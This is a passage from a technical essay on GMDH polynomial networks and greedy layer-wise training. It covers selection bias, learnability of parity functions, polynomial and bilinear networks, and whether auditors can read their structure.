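Here x₁₁ is the power of slow waves at one electrode, and the other three inputs are the power of faster waves elsewhere on the scalp. The network misclassified one of 32 test segments, as did a standard neural network and conventional GMDH. All the segments came from two eight-second recordings, one per person, so the result shows that the network can distinguish these two recordings but not that it can detect Alzheimer's.

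In the first equation, the effect of x₁₁ on y₁ depends on x₆₉. Raising x₁₁ by one changes y₁ by 0.3916 − 0.2312x₆₉, so the effect disappears when x₆₉ reaches about 1.7 and reverses above that. It is therefore too simple to read each equation as a weighted sum, as Schetinin and colleagues suggest doctors can, with the first two weights showing how much each input matters and the third showing the strength of the interaction.

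The larger network detects artifacts, which are stretches of an EEG spoiled by movement, muscle activity or electrical noise. Schetinin and colleagues grew it from 1,347 ten-second segments of one sleeping newborn's EEG and tested it on 808 segments from another. It has 11 units in four layers and uses seven of 72 inputs. It misclassified 28 test segments (3.47%), while labeling every segment clean would have misclassified 71. A standard neural network misclassified 31 (3.84%) and conventional GMDH 33 (4.08%), but these differences are too small to show which method is best.

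The 11 equations are easier to follow than they first appear. The builder fits every unit to the same target, so the output of each unit is itself an attempt to predict whether a segment is clean. The five units in the first layer are rough predictions from two measurements each, and they mostly say the same thing, that high power in the slowest waves suggests an artifact. The six later units blend these predictions. For instance, one of them computes

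0.0590 + 0.2810u + 0.3055v + 0.3670uv

which is about 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0.06 when both are 0. A reader therefore knows roughly what every intermediate number means, which is rarely true of a deep network. What the reader can't easily see is why six rounds of blending are better than one. Part of the answer may be that they hardly are.

### Luck among many candidates

Critics have long complained that GMDH lacks a firm theory. Anastasakis and Mort relay the objection that nobody had properly explained why the model with the lowest external criterion value should predict more reliably than the other candidates. Ivakhnenko answered that repeated experimental success amounted to proof. Statistical theory now provides a better justification for held-out selection under certain conditions.

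Suppose that N candidate units are all useless, and that a unit's measured score varies around its true value with standard deviation σ, because the held-out set is only a sample. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that a particular unit looks better than it is by at least tσ is roughly e^(−t²/2). Among N units, the builder should expect about one to reach the value of t for which N × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t shows that the best useless unit looks good by about

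σ√(2 ln N)

This comes to 2.8σ for 10 inputs (45 pairs) and 5.1σ for 1,000 inputs (499,500 pairs). Both figures are slightly high, since the exact averages for independent scores are about 2.2σ and 4.7σ.

Suppose the builder scores units by their correlation with the outcome. With 100 held-out records, σ is about 0.1, so the best of 499,500 useless units may show a correlation of around 0.5 by chance, which many researchers would consider worth publishing. With 10,000 records, σ is 0.01, and the best chance correlation falls to about 0.05.

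This gives reasonable support to the premise that selection is sound. The number of candidates rises more than 11,000-fold between the two cases, but a builder can hold the effect of luck constant with about 3.4 times as many held-out records. A large held-out set can therefore support a choice among a very large number of units, though the three data points in the British model are too few for a choice among 91.

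### Using the same held-out data again and again

The calculation assumes that the candidates exist before anyone looks at the held-out scores. In GMDH this is true only of the first layer. The second layer combines units that did well on part B, some of them by luck, and the builder scores these combinations on part B again. As Ivakhnenko and Ivakhnenko note, the method also uses the criterion to decide when to stop. *Polynomial Neural Networks Learnt to Classify EEG Signals* describes a further use of the held-out error, which is to decide when to stop adjusting each unit's weights.

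Cynthia Dwork and colleagues examined this kind of reuse in *The reusable holdout* (*Science*, 2015). If an analyst fixes k questions in advance and answers them with n held-out records, the largest error scales roughly as √(ln k / n). If each question may depend on earlier answers, the error can scale as √(k / n). With 10,000 records and 1,000 questions, the first expression is about 0.03 and the second about 0.3.

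One of their experiments closely resembles a layer of GMDH. They generated 10,000 random variables unrelated to the labels, along with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. They kept the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored about 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. Each variable predicted those records slightly better than chance by accident, and combining 500 of them produced the higher score.

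Their remedy, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. For each question, the program compares the answers from the training and held-out sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out records. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added. In the experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. However, the program can correct only a limited number of disagreements before the held-out set is used up, and the noise makes small improvements harder to detect.

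Builders can also use simpler methods, such as setting aside a third set of data and using it only once, after growth has ended. This gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy but does not improve the choice of units. Giving each layer its own held-out records does improve the choice, but leaves fewer records for each layer. Builders can also shuffle the outcomes at random and repeat the whole growth process many times. If networks grown from shuffled data often score as well as the real one, the real network's score is little evidence that it has found a real pattern.

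An auditor should therefore ask how many held-out records the builder had, how many candidates the builder used them to compare, and whether the reported accuracy was measured on data not used in the selection. The last point is often unclear in GMDH papers, but this is easy to fix.

### Different structures with equal scores

Even with more data and better bookkeeping, selection can still be a problem when inputs are correlated, because very different models can predict almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

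Suppose y equals x₁ plus noise of variance one, and a second input has a correlation of 0.99 with x₁ but no influence of its own. A unit built on the wrong input has an error variance only 2% higher than a unit built on the right one. With 100 held-out records and normally distributed data, the wrong unit has the lower held-out error about one time in four. If a network involves ten independent choices like this, two separate splits of the data will lead to the same ten choices only about once in a hundred, although the accuracy will be almost the same every time.

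Schetinin and Kostunin report this sort of instability from their own experience with GMDH. They found that the model's structure and weights depended on how they divided the data, how many units they kept in each layer and which external criterion they used.

The newborn recordings provide a real example. In *The Combined Technique for Detection of Artifacts in Clinical Electroencephalograms*, Schetinin and Schult used what appear to be the same two recordings, but with 36 candidate inputs instead of 72. Their best polynomial network had seven units and eight inputs, and classified 97.4% of the test segments correctly. It shared only one input with the 11-unit network, partly because three of that network's inputs were not among the 36 candidates. Their decision tree used only two inputs, neither of which appeared in the eight-input network, and classified 97.3% correctly, one segment fewer.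 These were the best results from 30 runs, so the accuracies are all somewhat inflated, but they give no reason to prefer one structure to another.

Ivakhnenko originally hoped that GMDH would reveal a system's true structure. In 1971 he wrote that in a GMDH equation "every coefficient is the true weight of the argument associated with it", and he proposed to settle whether capitalism or socialism was more productive by comparing their polynomials. But by 1995, he and his co-author described the "main result" of GMDH theory differently: with noisy data and few records, the external criterion selects a "nonphysical" model, which is simpler than the full physical law and predicts better. One system may have many such models, depending on the noise and the amount of data. Selection by predictive accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee the true structure, even when it works as intended.

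An auditor can still see from a GMDH network's equations what the network computes. If an equation contains a person's postcode, the network uses it, but that does not show that postcode affects the outcome being predicted. A network that leaves out postcode might still take account of where people live through a correlated input, such as the price of their home. If several structures predict equally well, overseers can insist on one that avoids an objectionable input.

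The choice between two correlated inputs also matters when circumstances change, because they are interchangeable only while they move together. Schetinin and Schult tested trees grown from one newborn's EEG on recordings of 20 others, and accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 64.4% for calling every segment clean. Different experts had labelled the new recordings, perhaps by different standards, which may explain some of the fall. The tree grown from one newborn had relied mainly on the slowest waves. When they used 20 newborns for training instead, their two best trees relied only on fast waves, a difference that held-out segments from the first newborn could not have revealed.

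A useful precaution is to grow the model on many different splits of the data and count how often each input or unit survives. Statisticians call a formal version of this stability selection. A reader can take an input that appears in 95 of 100 models more seriously than one that appears in 30. Correlated inputs complicate the count, because two near-copies may each appear in only half of the models even though every model contains one of them, so it is better to count similar inputs as a group.

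### Where people use GMDH now

GMDH is still used, mainly in engineering, environmental science and forecasting. Typical applications in the mid-2020s include predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients and the flow of a river from recent measurements. Most have roughly four to twenty inputs, nearly all named variables. The EEG networks, with just over 70 candidates, were large by this standard. Anastasakis and Mort mention a version that raised the limit from 80 inputs to 120 by trying only a random selection of pairs.

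Modern computers could handle many more inputs. A language model layer with 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million pairs, and fitting a six-coefficient quadratic to each is manageable. By the formula for selection luck, the first layer of the grown model would need only about four times as many held-out records as a model with ten inputs. Correlated activations would be a harder problem, because many different sets of units could then score equally well, and the activations would have no names to help the reader choose between them.

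## What step-by-step growth fails to find

A large held-out set keeps a builder from accepting units that score well by luck. It does not keep the builder from discarding a unit that predicts nothing yet but that a later step will need. If gradient descent avoids this second mistake and constructive methods do not, deep networks will learn some functions that constructive methods cannot, however carefully they are applied.

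### When the parts predict nothing

Suppose that every input is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, and that

y = x₁x₂x₃

In this parity function, y is +1 if an even number of the three inputs are −1, and −1 otherwise. The three inputs together determine y, but someone who knows only one or two of them can do no better than guess.

Suppose the answer is x₁x₂x₃, the product of three of 1,000 inputs. A GMDH builder starts by scoring all 499,500 pairs of inputs, none of which has any predictive value on its own. Three of the pairs (x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃) would be useful later, because multiplying each by the remaining input gives the answer. But the scores differ only by chance, so a builder that keeps the best 1,000 units has only about a 0.6% chance of keeping one of those three. More held-out records don't help, because they just bring all the scores closer to zero.

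The builder could test larger groups instead. There are about 166 million triples, which a computer that fits a million units a second could test in three minutes. But the roughly 8 × 10¹² groups of five would take three months, and groups of ten would take eight billion years.

Data is not the obstacle. By the earlier formula for selection luck, with 1,000 held-out records the best of 8 × 10¹² useless groups would reach a correlation of only about 0.24, while the right group reaches 1. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, accordingly describe the problem as "statistically easy but computationally hard". (If the data contain no noise, a program that already suspects a parity can find the group by solving linear equations, but noise ruins this shortcut.)

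Searching over whole formulas has the same problem. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (2018) considers the parity of all n inputs, scored on every possible combination of them. Every wrong formula gets exactly half of the cases wrong, so the score can't guide the search toward a correct one. A simple search needs almost exponentially many steps, even when the only operation it may use is the parity of two inputs.

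*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) builds the same function in a readable form, as a balanced tree of n − 1 identical units, each of which takes the parity of two numbers. Finding such a tree is hard, even though anyone could check it.

A small change to the function makes growth easy:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The table shows how much of the variance in y a model can explain if it uses only products of limited length.

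| Longest product allowed | y = x₁x₂x₃ | y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| One input | 0 | 1/3 |
| Two inputs | 0 | 2/3 |
| Three inputs | 1 | 1 |

A builder who adds one product at a time finds x₁ first, then x₁x₂ by multiplying x₁ by each of the other inputs, then x₁x₂x₃ in the same way. At each step, the builder chooses among at most a few thousand candidates. But the builder must return to the original inputs every time, as Schetinin and colleagues did in their Alzheimer's network. Because x₃ is useless in every pair, a version of GMDH that passes on only the surviving units would lose it in the first layer.

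Rules that people write down usually give partial signals too. Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who are young, unemployed and in debt, and each condition independently holds for half of applicants. Each condition alone then has a correlation of 0.38 with refusal, so a builder can find them one by one. Parities are more likely where somebody wanted a rule to be hard to find, such as a secret trigger planted in a model, and an overseer would particularly want to catch those cases.

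### Gradient descent has a similar limit

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, used the same two functions to study what neural networks can learn. They trained a very wide network with one hidden layer by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a fresh batch of examples at each step. Each example had d inputs, each either +1 or −1, and only a few of them affected the output.

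They proved that the network can learn from a number of examples proportional to d only if the function has the "merged-staircase property", which means its terms can be ordered so that each introduces at most one new input. The functions x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ and x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ both qualify. The function x₁x₂x₃ doesn't, because its only term introduces three inputs, and x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't because x₃x₄ introduces two. The condition is also nearly sufficient, since the only exceptions are special symmetric cases that almost any change of coefficients removes.

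This happens because, when the first-layer weights start at zero, the gradient for the weight on an input is proportional to the average of the error times that input. For x₁x₂x₃ this average is zero for every input, so no weight has a direction to move in. For the staircase function, the weight on x₁ grows, and once the hidden nodes depend on x₁, the term x₁x₂ produces a gradient for the weight on x₂.

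Failing the condition makes learning slow, but not impossible. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that any term introduces, when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. They conjecture that training time for a function of d inputs grows roughly as d² if the leap is one or two and as d^leap if it is larger, and they prove a version of this for certain functions under technical assumptions. With 1,000 inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms, the staircase would take about a million steps and x₁x₂x₃ about a billion. In experiments, Barak and colleagues found that a variety of networks learn parities of k inputs out of n in roughly n^O(k) steps, which is close to the known lower limit for methods of this type. The error stays flat for a long time and then falls abruptly,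 although the weights move steadily towards the solution throughout.

*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs for Recursive Adaptive Partitioning Estimators* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct comparison with constructive methods. It analyses decision trees that a program grows greedily, always making the split that helps most immediately. The number of records needed again depends on the merged-staircase property. It grows exponentially with d for functions that lack the property, but only with the logarithm of d for functions that have it, which is fewer records than Abbe and colleagues' result requires for networks.

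Gradient descent shares this handicap, but it can be much worse for constructive methods. For gradient descent, the difficulty rises steeply with the size of the leap, while a greedy tree may never recover. An exhaustive search for the best tree would avoid the problem and need few records, but it is computationally infeasible.

### Later layers can correct earlier ones

Joint training may have another advantage, even on functions where every step gives a signal. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that a layer trained on its own learns slightly the wrong thing, and that training the layers above it at the same time puts this right. Their example is

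y = x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, the builder would first learn the simple part, x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and then use it to build the complicated part in brackets. But fitting the best polynomial of degree four usually gives something else, such as (x₁² + √0.1 x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴. The x₃ term appears because it approximates some of the complicated part, which the lower layer cannot represent properly. If the builder then freezes that layer, every later layer has to use its distorted output.

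When all the layers train together, the upper layer gradually takes over the complicated part. This removes that part from the error used to train the lower layer, and the lower layer moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of stochastic gradient descent can learn a class of such layered quadratic functions, with time and data that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs d. The assumptions are demanding:

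- The inputs follow a Gaussian or similarly well-behaved distribution.
- The function has the same layered form as the network, with layers that narrow quickly.
- Each layer contributes much less to the output than the one below it.
- The depth grows more slowly than log log d, which is only about 2.6 for a million inputs.

They also prove that several methods without layers cannot learn these functions efficiently. They argue that layer-by-layer training is unlikely to succeed, but do not prove that it fails.

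Their experiments are more direct evidence. They trained the first nine convolutional layers of an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, then froze those layers and trained the rest. The finished network classified 69.8% of test images correctly. Allowing the last four of the nine layers to change during the second stage raised this to 76.2%, and allowing the last eight raised it to 79.9%, about the same as training everything together (79.3%). The changes were small, with an average correlation of 0.965 between a node's weights before and after. This is a problem for an auditor, because layers that look almost the same can differ by ten percentage points in the accuracy they give the network.

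The theorem allows for some kinds of growth. The algorithm in its proof adds layers in stages, as a constructive method does, but keeps adjusting the earlier ones. This suggests that the damage comes from freezing units, so a builder could grow a readable model and refit all its units after each addition. An auditor who had already read the early units would then have to read them again.

### Layer-by-layer methods with good results

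*An Algorithm for Training Polynomial Networks*, by Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2013), offers a guarantee that GMDH lacks. Their algorithm, the Basis Learner, relies on the fact that a model's predictions on m training records are just a list of m numbers. However many polynomials there are, at most m of them can give lists that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The algorithm works as follows:

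1. Make a first layer of weighted sums of the inputs, enough to reproduce any linear function on the training records.
2. Multiply each unit in the latest layer by each unit in the first layer.
3. Keep a product only if its values on the training records are not a weighted sum of those already kept.
4. Fit a weighted sum of all the units to the outcome, and check its error on held-out data.
5. Repeat from step 2 until that error is low enough.

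Training error never rises as the network grows, and it reaches zero after at most m rounds if no two of the m training records have identical inputs. Growing the network takes memory proportional to m² and time proportional to dm⁴, where d is the number of inputs per record. For 10,000 images of 784 pixels, dm⁴ is about 8 × 10¹⁸.

The guarantee covers only training error, which Ivakhnenko had already rejected as a guide. It doesn't solve the parity problem either. A set of 1,000 inputs has more than 166 million products of up to three inputs, so a network built from 10,000 records can fit every record perfectly without identifying x₁x₂x₃.

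Livni and colleagues also give a faster version that limits the width of each layer and picks the products most correlated with the remaining error. This version again has the original difficulty with parities, but it had lower error than a standard network with one hidden layer on all eight sets of small images tested. On one set, which involved recognising convex shapes, it also beat all six older methods in the comparison, with 15.45% error against 18.41% for the next best.

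These networks are only partly readable. Each unit after the first layer multiplies just two numbers, and versions with denser connections tended to overfit. But the first layer mixes all the pixels, and when Livni and colleagues replaced it with products of individual pixels, the results were "quite inferior".

An older method, cascade-correlation, adds single units. Fahlman and Lebiere (1989), in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, start with a network that has no hidden units. They train each new unit to make its output v vary as closely as possible with the network's remaining error e, by maximising

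S = |Σₚ (vₚ − v̄)(eₚ − ē)|

where p runs over the training records and the bars denote averages. They then freeze the unit's incoming weights, retrain the output weights and add another unit. Each new unit receives all the original inputs and the outputs of all the earlier units.

In principle this escapes the parity trap. A unit that switches on only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all +1 has a correlation of 0.38 with x₁x₂x₃, even though no pair of inputs is correlated with that product. But with 1,000 inputs, training has to increase the right three weights together, and if the weights start near zero, the gradient gives almost no indication of which three. The unit also has a weight for every input and every earlier unit, so it is much harder to read than a quadratic in two inputs.

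The best-known success of step-by-step growth is on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trace their approach to Ivakhnenko. They train one layer at a time with a small temporary classifier on top, then freeze the layer, discard the classifier and start the next layer. With the simplest classifier, a weighted sum, the finished network of eight trained layers classified 58.1% of images correctly, compared with 56.5% for AlexNet, a well-known jointly trained network from 2012. Accuracy rose to 65.7% when the temporary classifier had one hidden layer and to 69.7% when it had two.

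On the same network, VGG-11, layer-by-layer training reached 67.6% accuracy and joint training reached 67.9%. However, much deeper jointly trained networks were already reaching 78.3%.

Allen-Zhu and Li do not accept this as a counterexample, because a temporary classifier with its own hidden layers can correct the layer beneath it. The rise from 58.1% to 69.7% supports them. A layer turns out better when its training partly accounts for what later layers could do with it, which GMDH's external criterion never does. The layers that Belilovsky and colleagues trained were also not readable, because each contained hundreds of filters that combined the previous layer's outputs. Their work shows that greedy training can produce an accurate network, without showing that the network can be readable.

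### Layer-wise training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on training blocks of layers separately mostly aims to save memory and communication, since each block doesn't have to wait for the rest of the network. Some of this work trains language models, but with several layers in each block.

Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, divided models of 125 million and 400 million parameters into two or four blocks, and trained each block to predict the next token through its own temporary output network. The resulting models had a higher loss than jointly trained ones, and in every design they tried, the gap was more than twice as large with four blocks as with two. For the larger model, the best design had a perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token) about 3% higher than joint training with two blocks and 6% higher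 with four. When every block was trained only to predict the next token, the first of four blocks had almost as low a loss as the whole model, and the later blocks barely improved on it. Each block had used its capacity for its own prediction instead of producing something useful for later blocks. Training the first block to predict the token after next as well reduced the gap, but doing the same with later blocks increased it.

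In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the largest models so far, with up to 2 billion parameters. Each block predicts through a copy of the final block's output table, which gives the early blocks some information about the later ones without passing gradients back. With two blocks, the 2-billion-parameter model's perplexity was 3.1% higher than with joint training, and with four it was 6.1% higher. At 340 million parameters the gaps were 3.6% and 11.2%, so they shrink as models grow. Yin and colleagues did not try eight blocks because the temporary output networks would have increased the smallest model's computation per token by 89%.

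The evidence on training strictly one layer at a time still comes from small image networks. Mansur and Zylberberg (2026), in *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, trained networks of four and eight layers without labels on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, and tested how well the networks' outputs separated the ten classes. Narrow networks did much worse with layer-wise training than with joint training, but the gap closed as the networks became wider. In one run of the widest four-layer network, layer-wise training peaked at 78.3% and joint training at 77.4%. With eight layers, joint training had the higher peak at every width they tried.

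Width probably helps because a wide layer can hold features that are not useful yet, much as keeping more units helps in GMDH. But it also gives a reader more units to understand. The last layer of that four-layer network had 8,192 channels.

Theoretical work still favours joint training. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) constructs a "deep staircase", a function whose later steps can be detected only through a signal passed back from higher layers, and shows that a method with such a signal recovers features that its forward-only counterpart misses. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) analyses layer-wise training because the mathematics is simpler, but says that joint training is probably better, partly because upper layers can start using a feature as soon as it is good enough. However, *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*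 (2025) reports that jointly trained networks also develop roughly layer by layer, which would help explain why greedy layer-wise training comes as close to joint training as it does.

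## Polynomial networks and how their terms multiply

Greedy growth can miss useful units. Even when it finds the right ones, it produces a set of small quadratics that anyone can read one at a time but that a reader also has to understand together. Polynomials are a good test of whether that is possible, because the terms in an assembly are easy to count exactly.

### Counting the terms

A quadratic in two quadratics has degree four, so every extra layer of a GMDH network doubles the degree. A polynomial of degree k in n inputs can have as many as

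C(n + k, k) = (n + k)! / (n! k!)

monomials, counting the constant. Consider a GMDH tree in which eight inputs feed four units, those four feed two, and those two feed one. The seven units have six coefficients each, or 42 altogether. Multiplied out, the tree is a polynomial of degree 8, and a polynomial of that degree in eight inputs can have up to C(16, 8) = 12,870 terms. The tree produces only 3,638 of them, because inputs on different branches meet late and cannot combine freely.

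| Layers | Inputs | Coefficients in the units | Degree | Most terms possible | Terms the tree produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 4 | 70 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 8 | 12,870 | 3,638 |
| 4 | 16 | 90 | 16 | 601 million | 13.8 million |

In the three-layer tree, 42 numbers determine all 3,638 coefficients, so changing one number in a first-layer unit changes hundreds of terms. An auditor who objects to a single product, say age times postcode, usually cannot delete it without changing other terms.

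Ivakhnenko's model of the British economy is far outside the range of the table. At most 43 units in its six layers affect the output, with 258 coefficients, but a polynomial of degree 64 in 14 inputs can have about 10¹⁵ terms.

### The same model in two forms

Suppose a hospital's model of length of stay uses age (x₁), blood pressure (x₂), number of medicines (x₃) and kidney function (x₄), each measured from the average patient. It has three units, and most of their coefficients happen to be zero:

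u = 2 + x₁ + x₁x₂

v = 1 + x₃ − x₃x₄

y = u² + uv

Multiplied out, the model is

y = 6 + 5x₁ + 2x₃ + x₁² + 5x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ − 2x₃x₄ + 2x₁²x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₃x₄ + x₁²x₂² − x₁x₂x₃x₄

The nested form is short, but u and v don't stand for anything with a name. In the expanded form, every term is a product of things a doctor recognises, but there are twelve terms, and there would be 54 if none of the coefficients were zero.

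Each form suits different questions. In the nested form, one more medicine changes v by 1 − x₄, so y changes by u(1 − x₄). Whether the stay gets longer depends partly on the sign of u, a mixture of age and blood pressure that has no medical name. In the expanded form, the same effect is spread over six terms. But to check whether age and kidney function interact, a reader can search the expanded form for terms containing both x₁ and x₄.

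Reading the units separately can also mislead. If u = x₁ + x₂, v = x₁ − x₂ and y = u² − v², the x₁² and x₂² terms cancel, leaving y = 4x₁x₂. The model's output depends only on the product of x₁ and x₂, which appears in neither u nor v.

If GMDH had grown this model, u and v would at least both be rough predictions of length of stay, like the units in the EEG networks. But a reader still wouldn't know how u differs from v, and a larger network has many more such units to tell apart.

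### Factoring the coefficients

Modern polynomial models avoid storing a coefficient for every monomial. They use the fact that any set of pairwise weights wᵢⱼ can be rewritten as a sum of squares:

Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ = Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ · x)²

Each factor uᵣ is a list of weights, one per input, uᵣ · x is the weighted sum of the inputs, and λᵣ is a positive or negative number. Products of three inputs become a sum of cubes, with terms λᵣ(uᵣ · x)³, and products of k inputs become a sum of kth powers. This is a CP decomposition, and it is low-rank if a few factors are enough. With d inputs and R factors, the builder stores R(d + 1) numbers for the terms of degree k, instead of roughly dᵏ.

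Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022), in *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, used this to build additive models with very many inputs. One of their datasets, a collection of newsgroup posts, has 146,016 inputs that measure word use. These inputs form 10.7 billion pairs, but 100 factors would need only about 15 million numbers.

The cost is that each factor mixes all the inputs. A weighted sum of 146,016 word scores has no obvious meaning, and squaring it doesn't help. For terms of degree two, however, a reader can get back to named variables, because the weight on inputs i and j is

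wᵢⱼ = Σᵣ λᵣuᵣᵢuᵣⱼ

An auditor can therefore calculate the exact weight on any pair of words without interpreting the factors. (In the models of Dubey and colleagues, this weight multiplies the square root of the two inputs' product, or the product of two learned curves, which keeps the terms on a similar scale.) Reading all the pairs is harder. In a model that identifies bird species from 278 attributes, such as beak shape, a penalty on the weights left only 6% of the possible pairs in use with competitive accuracy, but that was still about 2,300 pairs.

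The table compares the best version of these models at each degree with a deep network and with boosted trees. Lower scores are better for house prices, and higher scores are better for the rest.

| Task | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Deep network | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices (error) | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.501 | 0.443 |
| Credit risk (ranking score, 0.5 for guessing) | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.793 |
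| Type of forest (accuracy) | 77.7% | 88.6% | 96.9% | 88.6% |
| Newsgroup topic (accuracy) | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% | not reported |
| Bird species (accuracy) | 77.9% | 77.5% | 76.8% | 71.9% |

Pairs of inputs are enough to match a deep network on every task except forest type. Giving each input eight learned curves instead of one raised the degree-3 model to 94.1% on that task, but made it somewhat harder to read. Boosted trees beat both degree-2 versions on six of nine further datasets. In the bird task, the polynomial does only the last step, after an ordinary deep network has extracted the attributes from the photographs.

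Dubey and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, with 150 participants for each kind. Participants saw eight bird pictures with explanations, four for each of two species. They then saw five new explanations without the pictures and guessed which species the model had chosen. When shown the seven largest contributions, about three of which came from pairs, they were right 71% of the time for the degree-2 model. They were right 67% of the time for a linear model and 65% for a deep network explained after the fact by LIME, an attribution method. These figures exclude everyone who got the first question wrong. Accuracy peaked at seven terms and fell when people saw more terms. So people can follow one decision from a few terms, but the researchers did not test whether people could predict the model's behaviour from the whole list.

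Later work has done more to extend the method to new kinds of data than to test whether people can understand the resulting models. *Tensor Polynomial Additive Model* (2024) adapts the factoring to inputs arranged in grids, which the original method has to flatten into a list.

### Very high degrees

Chrysos, Moschoglou and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, applied factoring to much higher degrees. Their Π-nets build up a polynomial by repeated multiplication. In the version that *Regularization of polynomial networks for image recognition* (2023) sets out, each step after the first computes

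yₙ = (Hₙz) ⊙ (Jₙyₙ₋₁ + cₙ) + yₙ₋₁

where z is the input, Hₙ and Jₙ are tables of weights, cₙ is a list of constants and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each step multiplies by the input once more, so N steps give a polynomial of degree N.

Chrysos and colleagues had good results with pure polynomials, but their best results came from adding the usual fixed nonlinear functions, which make the network no longer a polynomial. Cheng, Chrysos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Operator Networks*, then reported that a purely multiplicative network, MONet, was on par with modern architectures. However, Wang, Gregory and Chrysos (2026), in *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition*, reported that a MONet with 33 million parameters classified 81.3% of ImageNet images correctly, while ConvFormer, a standard network with 27 million, reached 83.0%.

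Wang and colleagues closed that gap. Their polynomial network with 26 million parameters reached 83.9%, and one with 57 million reached 84.9%, compared with 84.5% for a ConvFormer of the same size. When they added attention, their largest model tied with its standard counterpart at 85.2%. Restoring the usual nonlinear functions in the smallest models lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The main networks still include a normalisation step that involves division, but a version built only from additions and multiplications reached 82.7%.

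Polynomial networks can be as accurate as standard networks at image recognition, but they are no easier to read. The degree can double with every layer, and the deepest networks have nearly 200 layers. After even 100 doublings, the degree would be about 10³⁰, and the variables are more than 150,000 pixel values that have no individual meaning. Dubey and colleagues had already called Π-nets non-interpretable because of their high degree and unreadable inputs. Wang and colleagues do not promise readability. One of their aims is to compute on encrypted data, where additions and multiplications take much less computation than other operations. They use polynomials as Ivakhnenko did, but they fix the architecture in advance and train it with gradient descent instead of growing the network by his method.

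### Reading quadratic layers through their weights

A more promising approach keeps each layer quadratic and looks for a better way to display it. In a bilinear layer, multiplication replaces the fixed nonlinear function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Any output of the layer, or any weighted sum of outputs, is then a quadratic in x with a table Q of pairwise weights. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) rewrite it using the eigenvectors vᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ of Q:

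xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢ · x)²

This is the sum of squares from before, but the factors are now at right angles to each other and come from the weights of a finished network. Because the squares do not interact, a reader can sort them by the size of λᵢ and study the largest first.

This works well on handwritten digits. Only a few of the 512 eigenvalues for each digit were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors reduced accuracy by about 0.01%. Viewed as images, the top eigenvectors showed recognisable strokes, such as the horizontal bar of a 5. They were also similar from one training run to the next, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, where 1 would mean identical. This makes them much more stable than the structures GMDH selects.

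Pearce and colleagues also found a fault by reading the weights of a model trained without added noise. Some eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the picture, where digits rarely reach. Without running the model, they used these eigenvectors to construct a pattern that made it misclassify digits. A person could see the problem because pixels have positions, even though they have no names, so their weights can be viewed as a picture.

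The activations of a language model have no such layout. To name them, Pearce and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that re-express activations as a longer list of features, most of them zero at any moment. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one output feature responds to negation words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words more likely to come next. It depends on the product of a negation feature and a negative-sentiment feature. A product of two inputs always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, since

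x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

and the feature's two largest eigenvalues were indeed 0.62 and −0.66. Sentiment alone activates both eigenvectors and they cancel, while negation tips the balance.

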